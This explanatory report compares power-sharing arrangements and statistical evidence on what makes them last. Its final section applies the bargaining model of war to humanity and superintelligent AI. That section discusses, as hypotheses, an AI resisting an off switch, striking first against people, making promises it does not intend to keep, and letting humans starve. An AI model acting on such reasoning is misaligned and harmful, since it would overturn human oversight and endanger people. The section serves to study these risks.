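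| Arrangement | Who gets a share | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's ministries | Any party with enough seats | Each election |
| South Tyrol's public jobs | Three named language groups | Each language census |
| Switzerland's government | The main parties, by custom | A vote in parliament |
| Seats in India's lower house | The states | A constitutional amendment |

### How the d'Hondt method works

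Northern Ireland shares out ministries by the d'Hondt method. Officials divide each party's seat total by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each of the largest results earns its party a ministry. If three parties with 41, 30 and 19 seats shared seven ministries, they would get four, two and one.

| Divided by | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 15 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 13.67 | 10 | 6.33 |
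| 4 | 10.25 | 7.5 | 4.75 |

The seven largest numbers are 41, 30, 20.5, 19, 15, 13.67 and 10.25. Party A therefore gets four ministries, B two and C one. The parties also choose in this order, so A picks first and B second.

If the next election leaves A with 31 seats and B with 40, the seven largest numbers are 40, 31, 20, 19, 15.5, 13.33 and 10.33. A and B now get three ministries each and C keeps one, without any negotiation. B also gets the first pick.

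With so few ministries to divide, each party's share only roughly matches its seats. B has nine more seats than A but the same number of ministries. If B had won 42 seats and A 29, B would have had four ministries and A two. A small change in votes can shift a ministry from one party to another, although the party that loses it can win it back at the next election.

### Northern Ireland

The 1998 agreement ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Most unionists are Protestant and most nationalists are Catholic. In the 2001 census, 53 percent of people came from Protestant backgrounds and 44 percent from Catholic ones. By 2021 the Catholic share had risen to 46 percent and the Protestant share had fallen to 43.5 percent.

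The agreement set no shares for Protestants or Catholics, so nobody had to amend it when the census results changed. The makeup of the Assembly, Northern Ireland's parliament, changed too.

| Election | Unionist seats | Nationalist seats | Other seats | Largest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 54% | 39% | 7% | Ulster Unionists |
| 2007 | 51% | 41% | 8% | Democratic Unionists (DUP) |
| 2017 | 44% | 43% | 12% | DUP |
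| 2022 | 41% | 39% | 20% | Sinn Féin |

In February 2024 Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin became the first nationalist First Minister. Her party took three of the seven ministries under d'Hondt, the DUP took two, and the Alliance Party and the Ulster Unionists took one each. The parties filled an eighth ministry, justice, by a separate vote.

Population growth explains less of Sinn Féin's first place in 2022 than one would expect from the census, because nationalists held the same share of seats that year as in 1998. The share that unionists lost went mainly to parties that belong to neither side, such as Alliance. Sinn Féin came first because most nationalists had united behind it while unionists were still divided.

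The change of First Minister also took little formal power from unionists, though they lost a title that mattered to many of their voters. The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal authority, and neither can stay in office without the other. As deputy, the DUP's Emma Little-Pengelly could therefore block O'Neill just as she could have done as First Minister.

That joint office has repeatedly brought down the government. Northern Ireland had no fully working executive for about 40 percent of the time between December 1999 and February 2024. The British government suspended the institutions in 2000 and again from 2002 to 2007, in disputes over the Irish Republican Army's weapons and activities. Sinn Féin's deputy First Minister resigned in 2017 over a mismanaged energy scheme, which left the region without a full government for three years. The DUP's First Minister resigned in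 2022 over post-Brexit trade rules, which left it without one for two more years.

None of these crises was openly about how many ministries each side should have. The DUP's boycott began three months before Sinn Féin won the 2022 election, so losing first place can't have started it, though it may have made the party slower to return. The d'Hondt formula removed one source of conflict, but it could not make either of the two largest parties stay in government. When one of them left, Britain could run the region, a fallback few other divided countries can rely on.

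Parts of Northern Ireland's system don't adjust. Each Assembly member registers as unionist, nationalist or other, and some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. These decisions pass with either an overall majority that includes a majority of each group, or 60 percent overall with at least 40 percent of each. Members who register as "other" count only towards the overall totals. Their share of seats rose from 7 percent in 1998 to 20 percent in 2022, but their votes still carry less weight.

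Northern Ireland's settlement almost ended in November 2001, when the Ulster Unionist leader, David Trimble, narrowly failed to win the majority of unionists he needed for re-election as First Minister. Three Alliance members then registered as unionists so that he could win a second vote. In 2006 the parties agreed to replace the election with nominations by the largest parties, so the DUP would not have to vote for a Sinn Féin minister. The parties therefore did have to renegotiate the part of the rules that used fixed blocs.

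Another rule that depends on numbers requires the British government to call a referendum on Irish unity if a majority for it seems likely. A gradual change in opinion could therefore move Northern Ireland suddenly from the United Kingdom to a united Ireland. No formula divides the outcome in proportion to the vote, so the union with Britain would end even if unionists lost by only a few votes.

### South Tyrol's job quotas

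Italy took the mainly German-speaking province of South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War, and Mussolini's government encouraged Italians to move there. Italian speakers still held most state jobs in the province when a new autonomy statute took effect in 1972. The statute allocates public jobs to speakers of German, Italian and Ladin, a small Alpine language, in proportion to their numbers in the latest language census. The quotas don't cover the police or the defence ministry.

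The Italian-speaking share of South Tyrol's population fell from 34 percent in 1961 to 26 percent in 2011, then rose to 27 percent in 2024. Italian speakers' share of public jobs fell much more, because it had started far above their share of the population. But the government had 30 years to reach the quotas and could do so through new appointments. Cyprus's leaders, by comparison, agreed to meet their civil service quota within five months.

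The loss still caused resentment. In 1985 the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement, which opposed the quotas, became the largest party in the city of Bolzano, where most of the province's Italian speakers live. The party could not end the quotas. Though a minority in the province, Italian speakers had less to fear than most declining groups because they were the great majority in Italy, whose government controlled the police and the army.

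The system also requires anyone who wants a job under the quotas, including people from bilingual families, to declare a language group. Some may choose the group with more vacancies, which would make the census a less reliable measure of language. Self-adjusting rules based on a count therefore keep one problem of pre-determination, the need to assign people to groups, and add a reason to dispute or manipulate the count.

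### Switzerland's unwritten formula

The Swiss parliament elects a government of seven members. In 1959 it gave two seats each to the Radicals, the Christian Democrats (then called the Conservatives) and the Social Democrats, and one to the farmers' party that later became the Swiss People's Party (SVP). The first three parties held 51, 47 and 51 seats in the lower house, and the farmers' party held 23. Dividing the government seats by the d'Hondt method would have given the same result.

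Nobody wrote Switzerland's "magic formula" for dividing cabinet seats among parties into law or promised to update it. The Swiss People's Party (SVP) grew from about 12 percent of the vote in 1959 to 22.5 percent in 1999. The d'Hondt method would have given it a second seat after the 1999 election, but parliament refused. In 2003 the SVP won 26.7 percent and threatened to leave the government unless parliament elected its most prominent politician, Christoph Blocher. He won by 121 votes to 116, and the Christian Democrats lost a seat.

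The custom therefore adjusted four years later than a formula would have, and only after a threat. The change was also easier to reverse. In 2007 parliament replaced Blocher with a more moderate member of his party, and the SVP went into opposition for a year. The party did not regain two seats until the end of 2015, though it remained the largest throughout.

Switzerland, which faced no risk of civil war, divided its cabinet seats by a fixed formula for 44 years. When the formula changed in 2003, the Christian Democrats kept one of their two seats, and any party that lost a vote in parliament could still try to overturn the law in a referendum. A declining party can accept a smaller share more easily if it has other ways to defend itself.

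### India's frozen seats

India's constitution originally gave each state seats in the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha, in proportion to its population, with a new allocation after every census. In 1976 parliament froze the allocation on the basis of the 1971 census. In 2001 it extended the freeze until the first census after 2026, to encourage states to slow their population growth. The freeze shows that a parliament can suspend a self-adjusting rule when some groups expect to lose by it, although India's states are not former enemies in a peace settlement.

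Birth rates fell earlier in the south than in much of the north. According to The News Minute's *Explained*, the northern state of Uttar Pradesh added 111.5 million people between 1971 and 2011, almost as many as the whole of the south did. In *Issues for Consideration*, Surya and Sriram (2026) calculated how seats in a Lok Sabha of roughly its present size would be reallocated based on the 2011 census.

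| State | Seats now | Seats by 2011 population |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu (south) | 39 | 32 |
| Kerala (south) | 20 | 15 |
| Uttar Pradesh (north) | 80 | 89 |
| Bihar (north) | 40 | 46 |
| Rajasthan (north) | 25 | 30 |

By the same census, each member from Uttar Pradesh represents about 2.5 million people and each member from Kerala about 1.67 million, so a vote in Kerala carries about one and a half times as much weight. Southern leaders reply that allocating seats by current population again would punish their states for controlling population growth, as the government had asked them to do. Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Karnataka, Telangana and Punjab asked for the freeze to be extended by another 25 years.

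In April 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government tried to return to allocating seats by population and to raise the limit on the size of the Lok Sabha from 550 members to 850. No state would have lost seats, because the house would have grown by half. Tamil Nadu would have gone from 39 seats to 48, but its share of the house would have fallen from 7.2 to 5.9 percent, while Uttar Pradesh would have gone from 80 seats to 133.

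*Will South India lose Lok Sabha seats after delimitation?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that India's home minister, Amit Shah, called fears of a loss a "misconception" and said every state would get about 50 percent more seats. But the bill did not guarantee this. The southern parties had good reason to distrust an oral promise, since a later government could have followed the text of the law instead. The bill got 298 votes to 230, 54 short of the two-thirds it needed.

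In November the government put the promise into a new constitutional amendment. Hindustan Times' *Law & politics* (2026) explains that every state would get 50 percent more seats, whatever its population, and that the freeze on relative shares would last until 2051. The Lok Sabha passed it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, and the upper house did so two days later by 177 to 65. Outlook India's *Delimitation Bill Passes Rajya Sabha 177-65* (2026) notes that at least half the state legislatures must still ratify it before the president can sign it.

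Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026) reports that the DMK, one of Tamil Nadu's main parties, supported the amendment after its leader obtained written commitments on the state's share. Outlook India lists the DMK among the parties that raised concerns about the balance between the states, though the party could have raised concerns and still supported the amendment.

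In return, the amendment allows the government to reserve a third of the seats for women, perhaps in time for the 2029 election. An earlier law had tied that reservation to a future census. The deal required northern voters to forgo a larger share of seats. Hindustan Times' opinion article *Historic delimitation bill will fix map, but imbalance will remain* (2026) objects that their votes will still count for less, "only inside a larger House".

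If the states ratify the amendment, India will use shares from 1971 for 80 years. The freeze has kept the peace between north and south so far, but each extension makes the eventual correction larger. Southern states have more to lose from a return to population-based shares now than they did in 2001, and they will probably have even more to lose in 2051. Another extension is therefore likely, unless northern parties become willing to pass a change without southern consent.

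### Why a fair formula may not satisfy the declining party

A rising party has less reason to break a self-adjusting settlement, because its share grows as it does. But a declining party can expect to lose some of its share at every count, so it may refuse to sign, as southern parties did in April 2026, or fight before the losses begin.

In the bargaining model, a group whose share of the population is shrinking may fight even if the formula is always fair. Suppose group A has 45 percent of the population now and will lose five percentage points in each of the next four decades. Its chance of winning a war equals its share of the population. The groups divide a pie worth 1 in each of the five decades, and a war now would destroy a fifth of it and settle who gets the rest for good.

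A rule that follows population gives A 0.45 in the first decade, then 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, or 1.75 in total. If A fights now, it can expect 0.45 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.80, so it prefers war. If war would destroy a quarter of the pie instead of a fifth, A could expect about 1.69 and would keep the peace.

A formula that gives A five points more than its share of the population would also prevent this war. A would then receive 2.00 in total, and B would always get more than it could expect from fighting. A fixed share of 40 percent would give A the same total, but by the last decade B could expect 0.60 from a war, exactly what the settlement gives it. If A declined for one more decade, B would have a reason to break the deal. The adjusting rule with a bonus lasts longer in this example because A's share falls with its strength but stays above it.

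Few leaders plan 50 years ahead, so a slow population shift may not frighten them into a war. They do think about the next election, but a party that expects to lose a ministry in four years may still accept the rule if it has a fair chance of winning the ministry back. Northern Ireland's parties have that chance, unlike a group with a permanently lower birth rate.

Wantchekon (2000), in *Credible Power-Sharing Agreements*, models two parties that agree to share power according to votes in elections after a war, though either could go back to fighting. In the model, the agreement holds only if each party gets at least what it could expect from war, however badly it does at the polls. A party that could expect 30 percent of the spoils by fighting must get at least 30 percent of the power, even if it wins only 20 percent of the votes.

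The winner of the election may also try to take everything. Wantchekon shows that a party will keep to its share only if that share is worth at least its chance of seizing full control, minus the penalty for trying. A party with 60 percent of the power and a 90 percent chance of a successful takeover will keep to its share only if the penalty is worth at least 30 percent of the total. In the model, a joint force can impose the penalty, but only if both parties supply it with people and resources.

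His example is South Africa, where every party with at least 5 percent of the vote in 1994 could join the cabinet. Before the election, the parties set up joint control of the armed forces, so the vote could decide how many ministries each party got without also deciding who controlled the army.

### What protects a group that keeps shrinking?

A proportional formula gives a group nothing once its share becomes small enough. If the three parties in the d'Hondt example had 48, 32 and 10 seats, the smallest would get none of the seven ministries despite holding 11 percent of the seats. In 2022 Northern Ireland's Social Democratic and Labour Party, which had supplied the first deputy First Minister, won eight of the 90 seats and got no ministry.

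The simplest remedy is a floor, a minimum share that applies however small the group becomes. South Tyrol guarantees Ladin speakers, about 4 percent of its people, a seat in the provincial parliament. In India, the Lakshadweep islands had only 64,473 people in 2011 but elect a member of the Lok Sabha. A vote there carries almost 40 times as much weight as one in Uttar Pradesh, but one seat in 543 takes very little representation from the other states. A floor is a fixed quota, but larger groups can tolerate a small one, which gives the minority a voice but not the power to block decisions.

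*Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* considers two ways to help minorities without naming specific groups: limiting how many seats any party can hold, and giving larger parties fewer seats per vote than smaller ones. If seats followed the square root of votes, for example, a party with 20 percent of the vote against a single rival would get a third of the seats, and one with 1 percent would get about 9 percent. Despite this large boost, a party's seat share still approaches zero as its vote share does. A large party could also get around either rule by splitting in two and cooperating after the election.

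A minority's veto keeps its full force as the minority shrinks, which makes it more valuable to the minority and a greater burden on everyone else. If Northern Ireland's unionists or nationalists fell to five Assembly members, four of them could defeat any measure that required cross-community support. The Assembly's rules partly correct for this by requiring 30 members to sign a petition to demand such a vote on an ordinary bill. The DUP could do this alone until 2017, when it fell to 28 seats. Since 2022 the signatures have also had to come from at least two parties.

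Rights to schools, language or worship don't need to change with a group's numbers, because they don't give it a share of government. But a court has to enforce them, and the majority has to obey the court, which Cyprus's government did not do in 1963. Austria supported the German speakers in South Tyrol and took their case to the United Nations in 1960. In Wantchekon's model, a party's minimum share comes from what it could win by fighting. A group that could win nothing has no such minimum, so its floors, vetoes and rights depend on an outside power or a majority with its own reasons to respect them.

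Belgium's Dutch speakers have a reason to keep a fixed quota that underrepresents them. They are about 60 percent of the population, but since 1970 the constitution has required equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister. In Brussels, where Dutch speakers are a small minority, they are guaranteed 17 of the 89 seats in the regional parliament and half the ministers below the head of government. If they ended the French speakers' guarantee in the national government, they would put their own guarantees in Brussels at risk.

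## What does the statistical evidence say makes power-sharing last?

Political scientists have compared dozens of settlements to look for features that go with longer peace, since one country's history can't show whether its settlement lasted because of its rules or for some other reason. Their results conflict, partly because researchers use different lists of settlements and different definitions of success.

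### Does sharing more kinds of power help?

In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They recorded whether each settlement shared or divided political, territorial, military and economic power. They then used survival analysis, which estimates how each feature of a settlement changes the risk of a breakdown at any given time and can include settlements that are still in force. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement covered more of the four kinds of power.

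According to Sambanis, more than 30 of the study's 38 settlements included power-sharing, so the study mostly compares settlements that shared many kinds of power with settlements that shared few. Enemies who could agree to share four kinds of power may have been more likely to keep the peace anyway.

Hoddie and Hartzell's *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003) examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties fully carried out the military terms. Hoddie and Hartzell argue that leaders who do this give up some of their war aims and risk a revolt in their own ranks, which shows the other side that they are serious. But the parties can't finish merging their armies if the agreement collapses after three months, so lasting peace may explain full implementation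 as much as the reverse.

Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson reached a similar result with more cases. They found power-sharing terms in 70 of the 83 peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2004. Peace was more likely to last where the parties had carried out the military and territorial terms, but carrying out the political terms made no clear difference.

DeRouen and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements*, expected power-sharing terms to shorten an agreement if they required the government to give up a lot. The government would want to renegotiate, and rebels who expected this, or grew tired of delays, might attack first. Agreements from 1989 to 2005 tended to last longer when they took rebels into the army or granted regional autonomy. Those that shared posts in the central government tended to end sooner, but the difference was small enough that it could be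 due to chance.

These studies broadly agree that military terms help settlements last, but they give nearly opposite reasons. Hoddie and Hartzell think such terms work because they require a large sacrifice, while DeRouen and colleagues think they work because the government gives up less than it would by sharing the cabinet. The size of the sacrifice probably varies by country. The Philippine government gained influence by taking in former rebels, whereas Rwanda's hardliners seem to have feared losing army commands more than cabinet posts.

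DeRouen and colleagues also count an agreement as over when a new one replaces it, so a peaceful renegotiation looks the same in their data as a collapse. If two groups amended their settlement every time the balance of strength shifted, it would seem short-lived even though it was working well.

### Quotas, federalism and independent courts

Other researchers compare types of rules instead of adding them up. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, distinguish between three.

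- **Inclusive rules** bring groups into the central government, for example through ethnic quotas.
- **Dispersive rules** divide authority among regions, as federalism does.
- **Constraining rules** limit what anyone in power can do. They include independent courts, civilian control of the army and constitutional rights.

They tested how each type affected the survival of democracies between 1975 and 2015. Inclusive rules helped only in countries that had recently had a conflict, and dispersive rules tended to destabilise democracy in those countries. Constraining rules helped whether or not there had been a conflict.

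The result for dispersive rules doesn't necessarily contradict DeRouen and colleagues' finding that autonomy helped, because a peace agreement can last in a country that isn't a democracy. Sudan's president had come to power in a coup, yet the country's 2005 agreement held until southerners voted to leave.

*Building Bridges to Peace* (Mueller and Rauh, 2023) reports that the political scientist Scott Gates and colleagues also found that constraining rules had the strongest link with reduced violence. Gates's explanation is that ordinary people have less reason to join a rebellion if the government can't easily abuse them.

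The most recent evidence comes from *Engineering Democracy?* (2026), a paper posted in August that has not been peer reviewed. It covers 155 countries from 1975 to 2015 and compares each country with itself over time, after allowing for worldwide trends. Constraining rules were associated with better democracy. Dispersive rules had a small positive association and inclusive rules a negative one, but neither was statistically significant. Unlike in Graham and colleagues' study, the pattern was much the same in countries with and without a recent conflict.

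Independent courts and protected rights are part of what most people mean by good democracy, so their correlation with it isn't surprising. Such protections also work only if the strongest group respects them, which Greek Cypriot leaders did not do in 1963. Countries where powerful groups already accept limits on their power may have both independent courts and lasting settlements, without one causing the other.

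In *Power Sharing in Postconflict Societies*, Cammett and Malesky (2012) divide political power-sharing into shared cabinets, reserved seats, vetoes, quotas for public jobs and two types of proportional voting. Peace lasted longer in countries with closed-list voting, in which people vote for a whole party list. Cammett and Malesky think this system strengthens parties and gives politicians less reason to buy personal support, which leads to better public services and fewer reasons to rebel. They expected job quotas, shared cabinets and vetoes to cause bad government or deadlock.

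Closed-list voting and open-list voting, which lets people choose individual candidates, are both self-adjusting rules, since each party's seats follow its votes. But Cammett and Malesky expected open lists to cause instability. If their explanation is right, the benefit of closed lists comes from strong parties rather than the adjustment. Iraq changed from closed to open lists in November 2009, shortly before a bitter dispute over the banning of 511 candidates.

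### Rules on paper and power in practice

A constitution can promise a group cabinet seats that it never gets. In *Power Sharing*, Bormann, Cederman, Gates and colleagues (2019) compared formal rules around the world with data on which ethnic groups actually shared power. They found that the rules lowered the risk of ethnic conflict mostly by bringing groups into government, rather than directly.

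This fits the hollowing out of unity governments and suggests that studies of written agreements can miss a settlement's failure for years. But the finding depends on the assumption that nothing else affects both who shares power and whether conflict follows. A confident, well-armed minority might both get its promised ministries and deter attacks, so its weapons could explain some of the peace attributed to power-sharing.

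Even accurate records of the rules can mislead. Sambanis points out that Nigeria's states cut across the areas where ethnic groups live, whereas the Soviet Union's republics roughly followed them. A dataset that records only whether a country is federal puts both in the same category, although federalism gave ethnic groups much more autonomy in one country than in the other.

### What counts as a case, and what counts as success?

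Sambanis compared lists of cases for the same period and found that they ran from nine to more than 30, which is reason for caution about all these results. The shortest list comes from James Fearon and David Laitin, who looked at what the rebels achieved rather than whether the sides signed a settlement. Hartzell and Hoddie looked at the terms of negotiated settlements. Mueller and Rauh count individual agreements instead of wars, and have more than 440 of them.

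The studies also measure different outcomes.

| Study | What it covers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Hartzell and Hoddie | 38 negotiated settlements | Peace lasts |
| DeRouen and colleagues | Peace agreements, 1989–2005 | The same agreement stays in force |
| Graham and colleagues | Countries, 1975–2015 | Democracy survives |
| Bormann and colleagues | Ethnic power-sharing worldwide | No new ethnic conflict |
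| Mueller and Rauh | Over 440 agreements, 1989–2020 | Less violence within 18 months |

Lebanon's period under Syrian control counts as a success if the measure is years without war, but perhaps not if success requires that Lebanese leaders shared power freely.

The results also depend on which wars a study includes. Many studies include only wars that ended in a negotiated settlement. Wucherpfennig reports in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* that several studies that also include wars with a clear winner find that peace lasts longer after a victory. A kind of power-sharing can therefore produce a longer peace than other settlements but a shorter one than a victory. This doesn't make victory the better policy, since achieving it may take years of further killing.

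### Do governments share power where war is already likely?

Governments don't choose their partners at random, and their choices can hide or exaggerate the effect of power-sharing. Suppose one group has a 40 percent chance of rebelling if the government excludes it, and another has a 10 percent chance. The government shares power with the first, which lowers its risk to 20 percent, and excludes the second. A researcher who compared the two would find that the group sharing power was twice as likely to rebel, even though power-sharing had halved its risk.

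The opposite bias is also possible. A ruler who fears a coup may exclude the dangerous group and share power with the harmless one. The partner's risk is then 10 percent and the excluded group's is 40 percent, so power-sharing looks very effective even if it did nothing.

Wucherpfennig tries to correct for this with a model of the government's choice. In the model, a group compares what it could expect from fighting with the value of its share of power, which depends on how credible the government's promise is. Suppose full power is worth 1 and a group is promised 40 percent of it but thinks the promise is only half reliable, so the share is worth 0.2. If fighting would bring losses of 0.1 whether or not the group won, it will accept the deal as long as its chance of winning is no more than 0.3. With a fully reliable promise, it would accept until its chance reached 0.5. Institutions that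 make the promise more reliable therefore allow a settlement to survive a larger rise in the group's strength.

Wucherpfennig applied the model to data on 853 ethnic groups and 221 outbreaks of conflict between 1946 and 2017. The statistical method jointly estimates the government's decision to share power and the group's decision to fight, and allows unmeasured factors to affect both. The results suggest that governments share power in response to the risk of conflict, and that doing so reduces that risk.

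*Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict* supports the same conclusion. It covers 137 states from 1946 to 2013 and finds a larger benefit from ethnic coalitions after accounting for how governments choose their partners. However, the coalitions had almost no effect on coups. Both studies use the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, so an error in it could affect both.

These corrections are only as reliable as the models behind them. An ideal study would find governments that shared power for reasons unrelated to the danger of war. Wucherpfennig and two colleagues came closer in 2016 by using differences between French and British colonial rule to explain which groups entered government. But their study covers only 167 groups at the time of independence, and it can't show how their settlements fared as the groups' strength changed.

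Mueller and Rauh forecast each country's risk of violence from past fighting and about 5 million news articles, then compare countries that signed an agreement with others at similar risk that did not. For 73 comprehensive agreements, which tried to settle the whole conflict, the likelihood of violence was 20 percentage points lower after a year, and its intensity was 60 percent lower. Almost 90 percent of all the power-sharing agreements still failed to stop violence completely.

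This is probably the best evidence that power-sharing agreements reduce violence soon after signing. But leaders may know things that newspapers don't report, such as that a rebel army is running out of money, and sign because they expect the fighting to fade soon. The study also follows each agreement for no more than 18 months. Lebanon's National Pact and Cyprus's constitution both lasted longer than that before they broke down.

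Sambanis reports Nomikos's finding that settlements with guaranteed posts were more common where the United Nations was involved. If such settlements last longer, some of the effect that researchers attribute to the guaranteed posts may be due to peacekeepers.

### Has anyone measured the shifts?

Most of these studies record what a settlement promised or who held office, but few record how each side's strength changed after the signing. Without that information, they can't test whether fixed quotas fail when one side grows stronger, or whether self-adjusting rules do better.

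Wucherpfennig measures a group's strength by comparing its population with that of the groups in government. A group with 20 percent of the population facing a government whose groups make up 60 percent has a strength of 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25. If another group with 20 percent joins the government, the figure falls to 0.20, even though the first group is the same size. Wucherpfennig acknowledges that weapons matter too but are hard to measure for each group. The model also treats every year separately, so it can't account for a group that fights now because it expects to be weaker in ten years.

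Toft, in *Ethnic Demographic Transitions and Civil War*, comes closer by measuring population changes between 1945 and 1994. She sorted 588 cases by whether the majority's and minority's shares of the population were growing, shrinking or stable. In 471 of them, neither share changed much. Her nine categories add up to 633 cases, not 588, so the figures should be read with some caution, but large shifts were clearly uncommon.

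In a talk reported by the Wilson Center, Toft named two worrying patterns, a growing majority with a shrinking minority and the reverse. Her figures give weak support for the first and almost none for the second, which is usually blamed for Lebanon's war. The odds of civil war were highest where the majority shrank and the minority's share held steady, at roughly five to seven times the odds in the comparison cases. Faster population change was also associated with more war in most of her calculations.

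But the data contain only 33 wars, and Toft allowed up to 20 years for a war to follow a shift, long enough for many other things to cause it. She also wasn't studying power-sharing settlements specifically. Her results suggest that population shifts can be dangerous, but they don't show whether a quota increases or reduces that danger.

Better population data would be hard to collect, and the data are likely to be worst in the countries where researchers most need them. Governments avoid or dispute censuses, and Toft adds in *The State of the Field* (2005) that countries in conflict often can't hold one at all. Governments have also falsified or suppressed the results. Stalin's government, for example, merged several small nationalities with the Georgians and hid census results that would have revealed the scale of a famine.

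### Werner's study of renewed wars

The most direct evidence on shifting strength comes from wars between states. In *Werner studies the aims of war and the cost of peace* (Emory Report, 1998), Suzanne Werner said she expected a settlement to last "as long as the bargaining position stays the same". She thought conflict could resume if one side grew faster or changed regime. She partly blamed the Second World War on Germany's recovery, which made it strong enough to overturn the peace terms of 1919.

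In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Werner tested three explanations for why some former enemies fight again: they left the original dispute unresolved, they lacked a way to enforce the settlement, or they came to think they could get better terms. She found most support for the third, because peace was more likely to fail after the two sides' relative power had changed.

This supports the bargaining model, but a change in strength isn't always the original cause of a breakdown. A government may decide to break a settlement first and then build up its army until war is possible, as Germany did in the 1930s.

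Werner's results are also hard to apply to shared governments. Two states that make peace keep their own armies and territory, whereas partners in one government may have merged their forces. The partner gaining strength can then take the other's real power without fighting, while the settlement formally stays in place. A study that counted only renewed fighting as failure would classify Zimbabwe's unity government as a success. Werner's settlements also had no cabinet quotas, so they offer no test of whether a fixed share of cabinet seats fails sooner than one that follows votes or population.

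In a later study, *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) put more weight on the terms than on enforcement. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they resulted from outside pressure, and that they lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone one way. They argue that such battles make it clearer which terms fit each side's strength, whereas outsiders may stop a war before either side knows what it could have won.

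This seems to conflict with Walter's finding that civil war settlements need outside guarantees. But they could both be right, because a mediator can leave after pushing two armies into a ceasefire, while a guarantor promises to stay and punish cheating.

A proper test for shared governments would need yearly figures for each partner's soldiers, votes, money and foreign support, along with the offices it held and its actual power. Votes and offices are fairly easy to record, but the size and loyalty of a militia are often secret.

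## How far does any of this apply to humanity and superintelligent AI?

Some researchers expect AI systems to become far more capable than people at nearly every task, a level they call superintelligence. If such systems had goals of their own, humanity would be the declining party and AI the rising one. Nobody has negotiated a settlement between humanity and a superintelligent AI, so the evidence consists of theoretical models and comparisons with human conflicts. The models treat an AI as a party with goals because it behaves like one, without assuming that it is conscious.

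### Two groups in one country

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He assumes that their goals conflict with people's. This could happen because developers shape an AI's goals through training, which can produce goals that nobody intended.

One possibility he describes is a civil war, in which humans and AIs would resemble two ethnic groups in the same country. Humans would control the government, and the AIs would work for them with few or no rights.

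The two sides might fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. People also can't trust an AI that is growing stronger to keep today's terms, so they may attack early, and an AI that expects this may attack first. Some compromises would also shift power, such as an off switch, which would weaken the AI, or letting the AI improve itself, which would weaken people's position. Paine found the same problem when rulers give their rivals a share of power.

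Goldstein also thinks a war would be hard to limit. Armies sometimes spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but AIs may have no civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, or a place in democratic institutions.

He limits the argument to a wide middle range of AI power, because a much weaker AI would pose little danger and a vastly stronger one would have no need to bargain, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

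Near that limit, the bargaining model still allows a peaceful deal, but the deal is worth almost nothing to people. Suppose an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of what the two sides are dividing. People could expect about 1 percent from fighting, and the AI would rather fight than leave them more than about 2 percent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning. Roessler and Ohls reached much the same conclusion about power-sharing in African governments. The 2025 paper adds that there may be no such balance with a sufficiently intelligent AI.

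### Would property and contract rights help?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage. They argue that without such rights, each side does best by attacking, because an AI expects people to shut it down and people expect it to resist.

A contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose many small trades instead. People might, for example, offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. An endless series of such trades could be worth more to both sides than a victory. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it for breaking the law.

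The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

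But people also need energy to live. If energy is what limits the AI, it does better to keep the energy and let people starve, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They also accept that trade would not restrain an AI so powerful that it would lose nothing by attacking people. They would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would grant the economic rights before AIs become dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

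Fiji gives some reason for caution about relying on trade to preserve a settlement. Indo-Fijians had long been part of the country's economy, but that did not prevent the coups of 1987. The fall in private investment afterwards helped bring about reform, but a group that could manage without the other's labour would have felt less pressure to change.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (If Anyone Builds It), by writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against trusting a deal in which people let an AI become superintelligent in return for a share of the future. Humans sometimes keep promises out of a sense of honour, which evolved because they had to deal with the same people again and again. An AI would probably not develop the same feeling, and once it was superintelligent, nobody could punish it for cheating. Similarly, European colonists broke some treaties with Native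 American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

Even if an AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell a sincere promise from a false one, just as used-car buyers can't tell a working car from a broken one. The AI could offer tools for checking its promise, but people would have to trust the tools. An AI might also make a sincere promise and still be unable to bind the more capable system it later became.

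This argument is stronger against a single grand bargain than against small trades with AIs of moderate power. An AI that wants to trade again has a reason to keep its side of the current deal. But small trades help in the long run only if something still restrains the AI when it no longer needs to trade.

### When does exchange protect people?

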